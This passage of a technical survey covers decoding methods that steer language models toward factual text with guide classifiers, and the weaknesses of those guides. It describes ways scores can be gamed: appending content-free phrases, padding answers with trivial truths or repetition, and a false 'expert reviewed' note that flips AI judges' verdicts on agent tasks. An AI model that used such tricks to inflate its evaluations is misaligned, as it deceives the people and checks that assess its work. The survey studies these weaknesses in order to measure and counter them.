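
| Test | Ordinary entailment model | After training on fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that a language model planted | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| Errors that models made on their own | 27.5 | 47.6 |
| Fragments covering less than a third of the sentence | 4.9 | 27.0 |

Harary and colleagues balanced the planted set between supported and unsupported fragments, which may explain part of the gap between planted and natural errors.

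The guidance program penalises tokens that the entailment model rates as unlikely to be supported. A guided Llama model with 3 billion parameters matched the groundedness and speed of an unguided 8-billion-parameter model while using half the memory. This comparison is useful because the obvious alternative to adding a guide classifier is to use a larger model.

Like a classifier trained on Choi and colleagues' labels, one trained this way can't steer the model away from an opening that usually leads to an error.

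### Searching a tree of tokens

Choi and colleagues combined their classifier, whose training labels turn negative at the first hallucinated token, with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. In the search tree, each node is a token, and each path from the root is a possible continuation of the text so far. To choose one token, *KCTS* runs 50 simulations of four steps:

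1. **Selection.** The program walks down the tree from the text so far. At each node it moves to the child with the highest value of V + 3 · P · √N / (1 + n). V is the average classifier score of earlier simulations through that child, P is the language model's probability for the token, and n and N count the visits to the child and to its parent.
2. **Expansion.** At the end of the path, it adds the 50 most probable next tokens as new children.
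3. **Evaluation.** The classifier scores the partial text along the path. Standard tree search would complete the text first, as lookahead does, but Choi and colleagues skip this because completions are slow and their scores vary widely.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program adds the new score to the average of every node on the path.

After the last simulation, the program writes the most visited token and starts again from there.

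The selection formula balances the classifier's scores against the language model's probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a node has had 16 visits. Token A has a probability of 0.6, 12 visits and an average score of 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05. Token B has a probability of 0.2, three visits and an average score of 0.8, which gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the next simulation explores B. A token with a probability of 0.02 and no visits gets only 0.24. The search therefore spends little time on improbable text, even if the classifier would score it highly.

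The classifier is the language model itself with a small trained add-on, so it may share some of the model's misreadings. Its training data were also noisy. In 10,000 examples, Choi and colleagues swapped the reference passage for an unrelated one and labelled every token negative, including harmless openings. In another 8,832, they also cut the reply off at a random point, had the model finish it at a high temperature, and labelled only the new tokens negative. UniEval's groundedness score for these altered replies fell from 0.95 to 0.63, so some of the new text was probably harmless too.

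The test was the same as for weighted decoding: Flan-T5-XL answered messages from a dataset called Wizard of Wikipedia, using a given passage. The last row shows a version of the model fine-tuned for the task:

| Method | Guide's own score | Groundedness (UniEval) | Naturalness (UniEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 88.75 | 75.70 | 71.69 |
| Weighted decoding, *FUDGE*'s labels | 94.54 | 83.53 | 73.68 |
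| Tree search, *FUDGE*'s labels | 95.07 | 83.90 | 74.54 |
| Weighted decoding, new labels | 97.54 | 87.86 | 70.27 |
| Tree search, new labels (*KCTS*) | 98.30 | 91.78 | 62.32 |
| Fine-tuned model, no guidance | 97.90 | 95.16 | 76.44 |

Tree search added 0.4 points of groundedness with the old labels and 3.9 with the new ones, so the extra search was worthwhile only with the better classifier. Even then, the benefit depended on the task. On CNN/DM summaries with the new labels, tree search scored 96.03 for consistency with the article, compared with 96.64 for weighted decoding.

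The guide's score can be misleading. *KCTS* has a higher guide score than the fine-tuned model, even though the fine-tuned model is more grounded according to UniEval.

The same three raters, two of whom co-wrote the paper, gave *KCTS* 2.37 out of 3 for groundedness, compared with 1.95 without guidance. The improvement was just as large, from 1.81 to 2.24, among replies the raters did not consider copies, so more copying doesn't explain it. Unguided ChatGPT scored higher still, at 2.62.

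*KCTS* closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on the guide classifier, 66% on UniEval and 40% on the human scale. The gain shrinks as the measure gets further from the guide, though the comparison is rough because the scales are not equivalent.

The UniEval naturalness score fell from 71.69 to 62.32, while human ratings of fluency rose from 2.64 to 2.92. The human ratings are more credible here because ChatGPT scored only 57.62 on UniEval naturalness, although the raters gave its replies a perfect 3.00 for fluency.

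The search is slow because a 32-token reply can take 1,600 runs each of the language model and the classifier. But Choi and colleagues got 63% of the full gain in groundedness, reaching a score of 85.87, by guiding only the first five tokens and letting the model write the rest freely. This fits the idea that early errors lead to later ones, and it suggests a version of the method that needs less compute.

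All of these results measure groundedness in a passage that Choi and colleagues assumed to be correct and relevant. They warn that an inaccurate passage would probably lead to misinformation. Even with a correct passage, *KCTS* sometimes generated claims that the passage didn't support. For example, given a passage about the processing and purity of fish protein powder, it generated a reply saying that the powder tasted good.

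### Intervening only at risky points

Searching at every token wastes computation, because most tokens in an answer contain no factual claim. *Monitoring Decoding*, by Chang and colleagues, searches only where a larger reference model gives the generated tokens low probability relative to the guided model. After every few tokens, it divides the reference model's probability for each token by the guided model's and averages the ratios, giving slightly more weight to earlier tokens. If the average is low, it rebuilds those tokens with a small tree search, which extends each partial text with its most probable next tokens and keeps the texts with the highest ratios.

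In one example, the model begins nearly all of its answers with a wrong number, "24", so sampling more answers doesn't help. Replacing that token with "It" leads the model to a correct answer.

With Llama-2-70B as the reference model, the method raised Llama-2-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 38.2% to 44.1%. This is a relative gain of 15.4%, or about 24 more of the 409 questions. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B also improved. About 98% of Llama-2-7B's answers were still informative, so it was not simply declining to answer. The method takes 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding based on the published latency, or 2.7 times based on the published throughput. Methods that sampled eight full answers took 9 to 16 times as long as greedy decoding, based on latency.

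The ratio is a reasonable alarm but an odd way to choose a replacement. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.01 under the guided model and 0.05 under the reference model, while another has 0.5 under the guided model and 0.6 under the reference model. The first token is chosen because its ratio is 5 and the second's is 1.2, even though the second is 12 times as probable under the reference model. Chang and colleagues make such choices less common by considering only the two most probable tokens at each point.

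Rollback lets the model finish a claim, then removes it if it fails a check. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to image descriptions. Naming an object implies that it is in the picture, so the program can check the claim as soon as the word is complete. It uses a linear classifier based on how much attention each part of the model gives to the image and to the start of the sequence. If the estimated risk is too high, the program returns to the point just before the object, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue.

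The threshold determines how many correct mentions the program removes by mistake. Yang and colleagues set it to accept 90% of correct mentions on calibration images, with these results on the AMBER benchmark:

| Model | Named objects that are absent | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8% → 4.4% | 51.0% → 50.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.4% → 1.9% | 68.4% → 55.6% |
| Shikra-7B | 11.4% → 4.3% | 51.1% → 47.4% |

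LLaVA improved with almost no drop in its coverage of real objects, but Qwen2-VL's coverage fell by nearly a fifth. Qwen2-VL's average caption length on another benchmark hardly changed, so length alone would not have revealed the loss. A stricter threshold, which accepted only 70% of correct mentions, reduced LLaVA's errors to 2.8% and its coverage to 38.2%.

The same LLaVA classifier had a much smaller effect on NoCaps, a different set of images, where the share of captions naming an object that annotators had confirmed to be absent fell from 8.90% to 7.89%. Rollback took only 1.61 times as long as greedy decoding because 85% of the captions needed no correction.

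How accurately the trigger detects errors matters more than the rollback itself. When Yang and colleagues used only the model's confidence as the trigger, mentions of absent objects rose from 7.8% to 8.5% of all object mentions. A false alarm removes a correct word, and the replacement may be wrong.

Both triggers use information from language models rather than an external factuality classifier, but such a classifier could replace them. It would be harder to use for text than for objects because most factual claims take several words, so the program would have to decide where each claim ends and how far to go back. Blocking a wrong word also doesn't supply the right one. If the program blocks a wrong year, the model can still write another wrong year.

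### When search discards the right path

Rollback can return to an earlier point, but beam search can't recover a partial text it has dropped, so a single misjudgement can remove every continuation that would have led to a correct answer. *HaloProbe* (2026), for example, scores several continuations of an image description by the objects they mention, keeps the highest-scoring one and discards the rest.

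Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. A verifier, which plays the role of the guide classifier, scored partial solutions after each step. The program kept the best b of them, wrote eight continuations of each, and repeated the process until it had b complete solutions. The comparison was with b solutions sampled independently. The table shows the difference in coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems:

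| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, after training only on Levels 1–4 | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Search was clearly better with one solution, but with 32 it was worse at every level, even though it generated eight times as many candidate steps as it kept. In tests with 64 candidates per step, between 77% and 89% of failures occurred because the verifier discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

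Small error rates compound over many steps. If a search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one valid path at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it still has one is 60% after ten steps and 21% after 30.

Noise alone can cause such errors. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how a hopeless partial solution can get the highest score by luck. Suppose the true value of one valid path is one standard deviation of noise above that of every invalid path. The valid path scores highest 76% of the time against one invalid path, 39% against seven and 17% against 31. The verifier is still much better than chance, but it usually drops the valid path when valid paths are rare. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes best-of-N as a one-step beam search, so a deeper search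 repeats this risk at each step.

Beam search can do badly even with perfect estimates, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs such a case. In a simpler example, one opening's endings all score 0.6, while another's score 1 half the time and 0.1 otherwise. The averages are 0.6 and 0.55, so a search that keeps only the opening with the higher average discards the one with the best endings.

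Relying less on the scores helps. When Yu, Li and Wang sampled paths with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores, the program kept a valid path 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more often, depending on the problems and the degree of randomness. Completing each partial solution once and scoring the result with the same verifier also helped, by 1.7 to 6.0 points. This agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that scores are more useful for completed text. Joo and Klabjan keep a varied set of high-scoring paths instead of only the highest-scoring ones, which improved guided search by 17–35% on average.

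### From solutions to factual text

The decline that Yu, Li and Wang found is in coverage, which differs from the accuracy of a single final answer. Independent sampling may produce more correct solutions among 32, but a program still has to pick one, and an imperfect classifier limits how accurate that choice can be. However, Joo and Klabjan cite evidence that guided tree search can also be less accurate than best-of-N, and that the gap grows as the search gets deeper.

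Wrongly discarding partial text probably does less harm in factual writing than in mathematics in some cases. A summary can begin in many acceptable ways, so losing a few good openings matters little. A question with a single correct name or date is more like a hard mathematics problem, especially if the model rarely produces the correct answer. If the search discards that answer early, a better classifier at the end can't recover it.

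The nearest evidence outside mathematics is mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used a language model to score partial answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100. Results improved as the search grew from four continuations per step to 20. But for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, guided search was worse than generating a single answer, particularly when the search was smaller, whereas best-of-N improved consistently with more candidates. The scoring model also had the grading rubric, which a factuality classifier would not normally have.

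Nobody seems to have measured whether factual accuracy declines as this kind of search widens. Wan and colleagues tested lookahead with beams of one and ten, and Choi and colleagues used 50 simulations throughout their main tests. Yu, Li and Wang did not test larger verifiers, which might discard fewer valid paths. An experiment on factual text would need to widen the search with the same guide classifier and have people check the facts at each width.

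## Surface features that classifiers mistake for factuality

Training rewards a factuality classifier for using any feature of a text that helps predict its label. Some of these features make text accurate. For example, a summary that copies a sentence from its source can hardly misstate it. Other features only correlate with accuracy. If the true answers in a dataset happen to be longer, length predicts truth in that dataset, even though adding words to a false answer doesn't make it true.

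This distinction matters for steering because steering changes how often each feature appears. Suppose true and false answers are equally common, and a cautious phrase appears in 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. An answer with the phrase is then true two-thirds of the time, so a classifier is right to score it higher. But a decoder that favours the phrase will add it to true and false answers alike, and the phrase will no longer help distinguish them.

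### Cues in the training data

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well such features predict whether answers in TruthfulQA are true. The benchmark's current version gives one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. The researchers reduced each answer to six numbers describing its negations, hedging words, length and vocabulary. A simple classifier given only these numbers, and not the questions, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, or 62.5% without the count of negations. Negation is partly a legitimate clue here, because the right reply to a misconception is often a denial.

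Other datasets have different cues. In HaluEval's question-answering set, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, so the six numbers separate them almost perfectly. In TruthfulQA, true answers tend to be longer than false ones, so a classifier could learn to score long answers higher from TruthfulQA and lower from HaluEval. The same features weakly predict the labels in FEVER, SNLI and MultiNLI, three common sources of training data for entailment models.

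Namjoo and colleagues then trained nine small classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on new pairs of answers. In one set, a language model had instructions to write naturally, without shaping the answers' negation, hedging or length. In another, it reversed the cues, so that the false answer opened with a denial, hedged and ran longer, while the true one was a bare statement. Each set had 131 pairs, and guessing would score 50%. These are four of the nine, along with the classifier that saw only the six numbers:

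| Classifier built on | Natural wording | Reversed cues | Reversed cues, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 53.4% | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Six numbers only | 59.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Five of the nine classifiers chose the false answer more often than the true one when the cues were reversed. Removing the 314 training pairs that most reinforced the cues clearly helped five classifiers, but it made no significant difference to any of the nine on natural wording. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have missed the problem. A decoder might still run into it, because a language model can easily write the reversed answers, which are fluent English.

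These classifiers were weak even on natural wording, and they had no access to a source document. A groundedness metric can compare the text with its source, so it should depend less on style.

### Easy and hard summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether groundedness metrics measure more than surface features. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from six shallow features: shared word pairs, shared names, similarity between sentences, the share of new words, the share of new sentences, and the length of the source relative to the summary. They called a new summary easy if the network labelled it correctly with high confidence, hard if the network labelled it incorrectly with high confidence, and medium otherwise.

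All six metrics tested did better on the easy summaries than on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC, the two oldest designs, declined most sharply. UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini, used as a prompted judge, declined less.

Part of this decline may come from mistakes in the human labels. If the network predicts the true label 70% of the time and people mislabel 5% of summaries at random, about 11% of the summaries the network appears to get wrong are mislabelled, compared with 2% of those it appears to get right. Even a perfect metric would then seem to do worse on hard summaries. Label mistakes can't easily explain why some metrics declined much more than others, so reliance on shallow features is probably part of the cause.

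### Edits that should not change the score

A more direct test is to edit a summary and check whether its score changes when its factual accuracy does, and only then. Ramprasad and Wallace started with inconsistent summaries that people had minimally corrected. They also had GPT-4 edit the summaries in ways that shouldn't change the facts, such as paraphrasing or simplifying them. QuestEval's scores barely changed after the corrections, and SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore were overly sensitive to the harmless edits.

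In one edit, GPT-4 added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary without correcting the summary's original error. Scores rose on most metrics, often by as much as for a real correction. Averaging is one likely reason. If a summary's two sentences score 0.9 and 0.1, adding a sentence that correctly scores 1.0 raises the average from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the false sentence is still there.

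Ramprasad and Wallace also looked for phrases that raise scores without adding facts. They searched the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric for characteristic word pairs, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. On their own, these phrases scored more than 0.2 higher on average than real summaries with SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a human correction did. This was often more than the gain from replacing a small summariser with a much stronger one.

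Some individual changes were far larger. Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples because they are striking:

| Metric | Summary | Original score | Score with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 reached the UK on 29 November 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding helps confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 |
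| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

Rewording a summary without changing its facts can also lower its score. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to summaries reworded with negation, for example when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize". Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the rewording tests on science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers. UniEval gave lower scores to negated summaries in all three domains. A newer, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck was the most stable of the six metrics, but it also had trouble with negation, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased legal summaries.

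Neither study had people check every edit, so some score changes may reflect real errors that the rewriting introduced. The fixed phrases don't have this problem because they add no claim about the subject.

### How tone and length affect language-model judges

The content-free phrases hardly affected GPT-4o-mini, which also distinguished corrections from harmless edits better than the other metrics did. But prompted judges have other weaknesses, including sensitivity to tone.

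*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took 2,000 answers to factual questions and added either hedges such as "I'm not sure" or emphatic phrases such as "I am confident that". The LLM judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain form, 91.2% with emphasis and 73.7% with hedging. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% with hedging, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly. Hedging barely affected human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

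GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged (11.4%, compared with 17.9% without hedging). Hedging seems to have made it stricter overall rather than worse at telling right from wrong. In a reranker, however, hedged and plain candidates compete with each other. When choosing between a hedged correct answer and a plain wrong one, GPT-4o picked the correct one 88.3% of the time, down from 93.3% when neither was hedged. Llama-3-8B picked it 46.8% of the time, down from 77.0%.

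The experiment added hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. Real models may hedge more when they are wrong, and a judge that penalises hedging could then be right more often. But selecting answers with such a judge would tend to return the confident version of an uncertain answer, which is bad for a reader who needs to know how far to trust it.

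More recent evidence on tone is less direct. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scoring job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, though an interviewer might reasonably value confidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Notes that used "definitely" had more effect than notes that used "might".

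The note was in the judge's instructions, where a guided model could not normally write. Brown and colleagues also placed it in the record of the agent's work, where it still had about half the effect. This second placement is closer to steering, where the text being scored might include a claim that it is accurate.

Studies from 2026 disagree about how answer length affects judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found a correlation of at most 0.0103 between the difference in two answers' lengths and a judge's choice. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges clearly preferred answers lengthened with filler, while Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a fixed padding string produced a bias of 0.547 in a small judge and about 0.13 in stronger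 ones.

The methods differ enough to explain some of the disagreement. Norman and colleagues compared existing answers, whose quality varies along with their length, so differences in quality could offset a preference for length. Padding an answer isolates the effect of length much better. A developer would have to run the padding test on the particular judge they want to use as a guide, since even the direction of the bias varies between judges.

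### What the judge already knows

Ramprasad and Wallace's test with falsified documents showed that a judge's background knowledge can affect its groundedness scores. Unsupported summaries rarely outscored supported ones, but the average gap between their scores narrowed significantly when the document was false. In weighted decoding, a smaller gap gives the language model's probabilities more influence over the result, even when the supported text still scores higher.

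Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects. They gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a false one, such as a person who had never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. These are the accuracies on science questions:

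| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the candidates matched the reference and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. GPT-4o's result could therefore come mostly from rejecting answers that matched a reference that contradicted its stored knowledge, and Lee and colleagues confirm that this was the most common kind of error. Such a judge would give a reranker little guidance, but it would not necessarily rank the wrong candidate higher. But Llama scored only 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 27% of the candidates that contradicted the reference.

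With plausible false references, GPT-4o lost 22 points instead of 49. GPT-5 was almost unaffected in both cases, and Qwen was much less affected when it reasoned before giving its verdict. Stronger models may not remove the risk, according to *Task Matters* (2025), but its evidence on GPT-5.2 comes from how the model answered questions, not from how it judged answers.

If a document reports that a company has a new chief executive, a judge with outdated information might give a higher score to a summary that names the previous one. Steering generation with that judge would then make the summary both less grounded in the document and less factual. If the document is wrong and the judge's information is right, steering makes the summary less grounded but more factual. In either case, checking only groundedness or only factuality could lead to the wrong conclusion.

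Stored knowledge also can't correct errors that the judge itself has learned. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) shows that when training data contain a strong but misleading association, models state the resulting falsehoods confidently, and detectors that rely on the model's confidence miss them. A separate judge trained on similar data may have learned the same association, which would be one source of the correlated errors that limit panels of judges.

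### True claims that form a false account

Checking claims one at a time can miss an error even if every verdict is correct. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, generated by Llama-2-13b-chat, that lists his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year to an American football coach of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography gets a perfect FActScore even though it combines two people into one.

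FActScore checks each claim separately against all of Wikipedia, so two claims about "Dick Hanley" may be about different men. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone.

They collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share and had models write biographies from retrieved passages. Human annotators checked 100 biographies per model:

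| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023 version) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama ranks above Tulu on FActScore but below it on D-FActScore. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which made its individual claims accurate, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people. A guide classifier that checks claims separately would on average prefer Llama's biographies. Checking each claim as soon as the model finishes it wouldn't help, because each claim passes on its own.

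Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names, so these errors must be much rarer in ordinary biographies. They are also hard to catch automatically. The gap between Llama's two scores fell from 16.4 points to 8.9 when GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT replaced the annotators.

True claims can also combine into a false statement without sharing a name. Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain and Tokyo has about 14 million people, but a sentence saying that the first fact caused the second would be false, and neither metric would detect the error. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion under which splitting a text into claims is guaranteed to preserve its truth. It adds that a logically sound statement can still mislead, because readers infer more than the words strictly imply.

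### Which weaknesses a decoder can reach

Even if edited text can fool a classifier, text produced during decoding may not, because the decoder works with what the language model proposes, and the model assigns low probability to odd strings. How much protection this gives depends on the decoding method.

Under the common target, the formula for the λ at which two tokens tie also applies to two whole outputs. Suppose an output with a content-free phrase is a million times less probable than the same output without it. In the AlignScore example above, where the phrase raises the score from 0.33 to 0.76, λ would have to exceed about 17 for the version with the phrase to be preferred. In the MiniCheck example, where the score rises from 0.005 to 0.49, a λ of about 3 is enough. Adding a phrase most easily changes which version is preferred when the summary's score is very low, because a small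 absolute gain then multiplies the score many times.

Reranking ignores these probabilities when choosing among candidates, but it can choose the phrase only if a candidate contains it. If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the phrase, it would appear in about 0.001% of pools of ten candidates and 6% of pools of 60,000. Gradient guidance offers less protection because it changes the model's internal state, which changes the probabilities. Training a model on the classifier's score offers the least, since the model can learn to write the phrase every time.

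However, a fluent version of the trick may be common. Many models naturally begin summaries with "The document discusses", and Ramprasad and Wallace found the phrase by searching high-scoring real summaries. They tested it only as a fragment, so it isn't clear how much it raises the score as part of a normal sentence.

The other weaknesses vary in how easily ordinary generation could expose them:

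| Weakness | Does it occur in fluent text? | Evidence from steering for factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for reusing the source's words | Yes | Falke and colleagues' models gave a false beam-search candidate at least 96% |
| Sensitivity to negation, hedging or length | Yes | No direct test known; Eisenstein and colleagues suspect a bias towards short summaries in training |
| Preference for what the judge already knows | Yes, if the source conflicts with it | No direct test known |
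| Failure to notice true claims that combine falsely | Yes, even without steering | No direct test known |
| Higher score for an irrelevant source sentence | Yes | No direct test known |
| Higher score for a cut-off phrase | Rarely | No direct test known |
| Deference to a false expert note in the judge's instructions | No, someone else has to write it | Out of the decoder's reach |

Reranking by FactCC nearly doubled FactCC's score but left the other metrics unchanged, which shows that reranking can select text that one classifier overrates. The result doesn't identify which features caused the overrating. The sentence about the house "built for inspection" is the closest to a documented case of a surface feature misleading a classifier, because a real summariser produced it and its word overlap with the article plausibly explains its high scores.

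Researchers could fill much of this gap with candidates they have already generated. For each prompt, they would compare the chosen output with the rejected ones on negation, hedging, length, overlap with the source and mixed-up names, and have people mark the errors in each. If the chosen outputs contained more of a feature but no fewer errors, the classifier would be rewarding the feature itself. They would need to repeat this for each language model, because a classifier's weakness matters only if the model writes text that triggers it.

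## Vague, sparse and padded answers

A guide classifier with none of these weaknesses can still favour the worse answer, because factual precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Suppose a model writes a biography with ten claims, seven of them true, for a precision of 70%. Another version with only three safe claims, all true, scores 100% but gives the reader four fewer true facts.

If S of an answer's T claims are true, adding a claim with probability p of being true raises the expected precision only if p is greater than S/T. For an answer with 95% precision, adding a claim that is 90% likely to be true therefore lowers the expected precision. Expected precision is highest when the answer states only the one claim most likely to be true.

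Short answers are also more likely to be free of errors by chance. Suppose each claim independently has a 70% chance of being true, regardless of the answer's length. A three-claim answer then has a 34% chance of containing no errors, and a ten-claim answer has a 2.8% chance. In a pool of five short and five long answers, the chance that at least one is error-free is 88% for the short answers and 13% for the long ones. A reranker with a flawless fact-checker would therefore mostly return short answers, even though their claims are no more likely to be true.

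Exact conditioning has the same effect if the condition c means "contains no errors". Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the short answer by 0.34 and that of the long answer by 0.028, before normalization. A model that would otherwise write the long answer 90% of the time then writes the short one 57% of the time.

The usual correction adds a recall term, which compares the number of true claims with a fixed target K:

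recall = min(1, S/K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall. With K = 10, the ten-claim biography rightly scores higher than the three-claim one, 0.70 to 0.46. With K = 3, the order reverses, and they score 0.82 and 1.00. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding a terse model lowers K for every model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing which models were compared moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

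### Four routes to a higher score

An answer can gain precision without containing any more useful truth. Suppose a model believes that a certain scientist was born in 1950, and the real year is 1948:

| Route | Example | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "She may have been born in 1950" | Depends on how the checker treats "may" |
| Refusal | "I don't know when she was born" | Removes a false claim from the total |
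| Trivial truth | "She is a person who worked in science" | Adds a true claim |
| Irrelevant filler | "Scientists often publish in journals" | Adds a true claim about something else |

The effect of hedging on precision depends on how the answer is split into claims. Suppose the three errors in the ten-claim biography are hedged, as in "She may have been born in 1950". If the splitter drops the hedge, the checker receives "She was born in 1950" and rejects it, and precision stays at 70% once the other two errors are rejected the same way. If the splitter discards the hedged sentences because they assert nothing definite, only the seven true claims remain, and precision rises to 100%. If the splitter keeps the hedge, the result depends on the checker. A lenient checker could accept the hedged claims because a mere possibility is hard to refute, which also gives 100%. A stricter one would need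 evidence that she might have been born in that year.

There seem to be no published tests of how factuality classifiers score hedged sentences, so it isn't clear which treatment is most common. The closest evidence comes from the labelling rules in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which count a claim as unsupported when the evidence doesn't settle it. Under that rule, hedging a guess about an obscure person wouldn't improve its label. Prompted judges can even penalize hedging, since GPT-4o accepted far fewer correct answers when they contained hedges. Adding "may" to an answer could therefore raise its score with one guide classifier and lower it with another.

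A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is undefined and evaluators have to decide how to treat such answers. This choice can affect the score more than the method being tested does. FAITH, a training method that ended up producing answers of a few words, had a precision of 0.101 on a set of fact-seeking instructions when answers without claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when they were excluded.

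### Obvious facts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured in *CORE* how far trivial truths can raise a score. In one demonstration, they asked ChatGPT to state something obviously true about the French footballer Adil Rami and repeat it in different words. It answered that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league.

They then trained two models to write this way without the special prompt. One version learned to state obvious facts, and another to repeat easy facts and list alternatives for uncertain ones. These are the scores for biographies:

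| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Biographies by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies but conveyed almost nothing about their subjects. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

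Trivial statements help most where the model knows least. On medical questions, where Mistral's ordinary answers already scored 83.4%, obvious statements scored 83.6%.

The right-hand column shows the remedy. Core works between the splitting of an answer into claims and the checking of those claims. It

1. removes claims that follow from facts true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists";
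2. weights each remaining claim by −log P, where P is the claim's probability given those general facts;
3. keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another.

A claim with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 4.6. Several restatements of the claim that Rami plays football together count at most once.

The weights also stop a model from scoring well by covering every possibility. Suppose an answer claims that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails. One of the two must be true, so ordinary precision is 50%. The combined claim, heads and tails at once, is far less probable than it would be if the two halves were independent, so Core keeps it in place of the halves, and the answer scores zero because the combined claim is false.

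In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then appended sentences from the trained models. With enough padding, the damaged biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never did when Core was used.

However, Core computes precision over the claims it keeps, so an answer with three safe claims still scores 100% if they are informative and distinct. Irrelevant facts can also pass unless the user turns on a relevance check. The weights decide which claims Core keeps, but each kept claim counts equally in the final score, so an answer can omit its most important fact without penalty.

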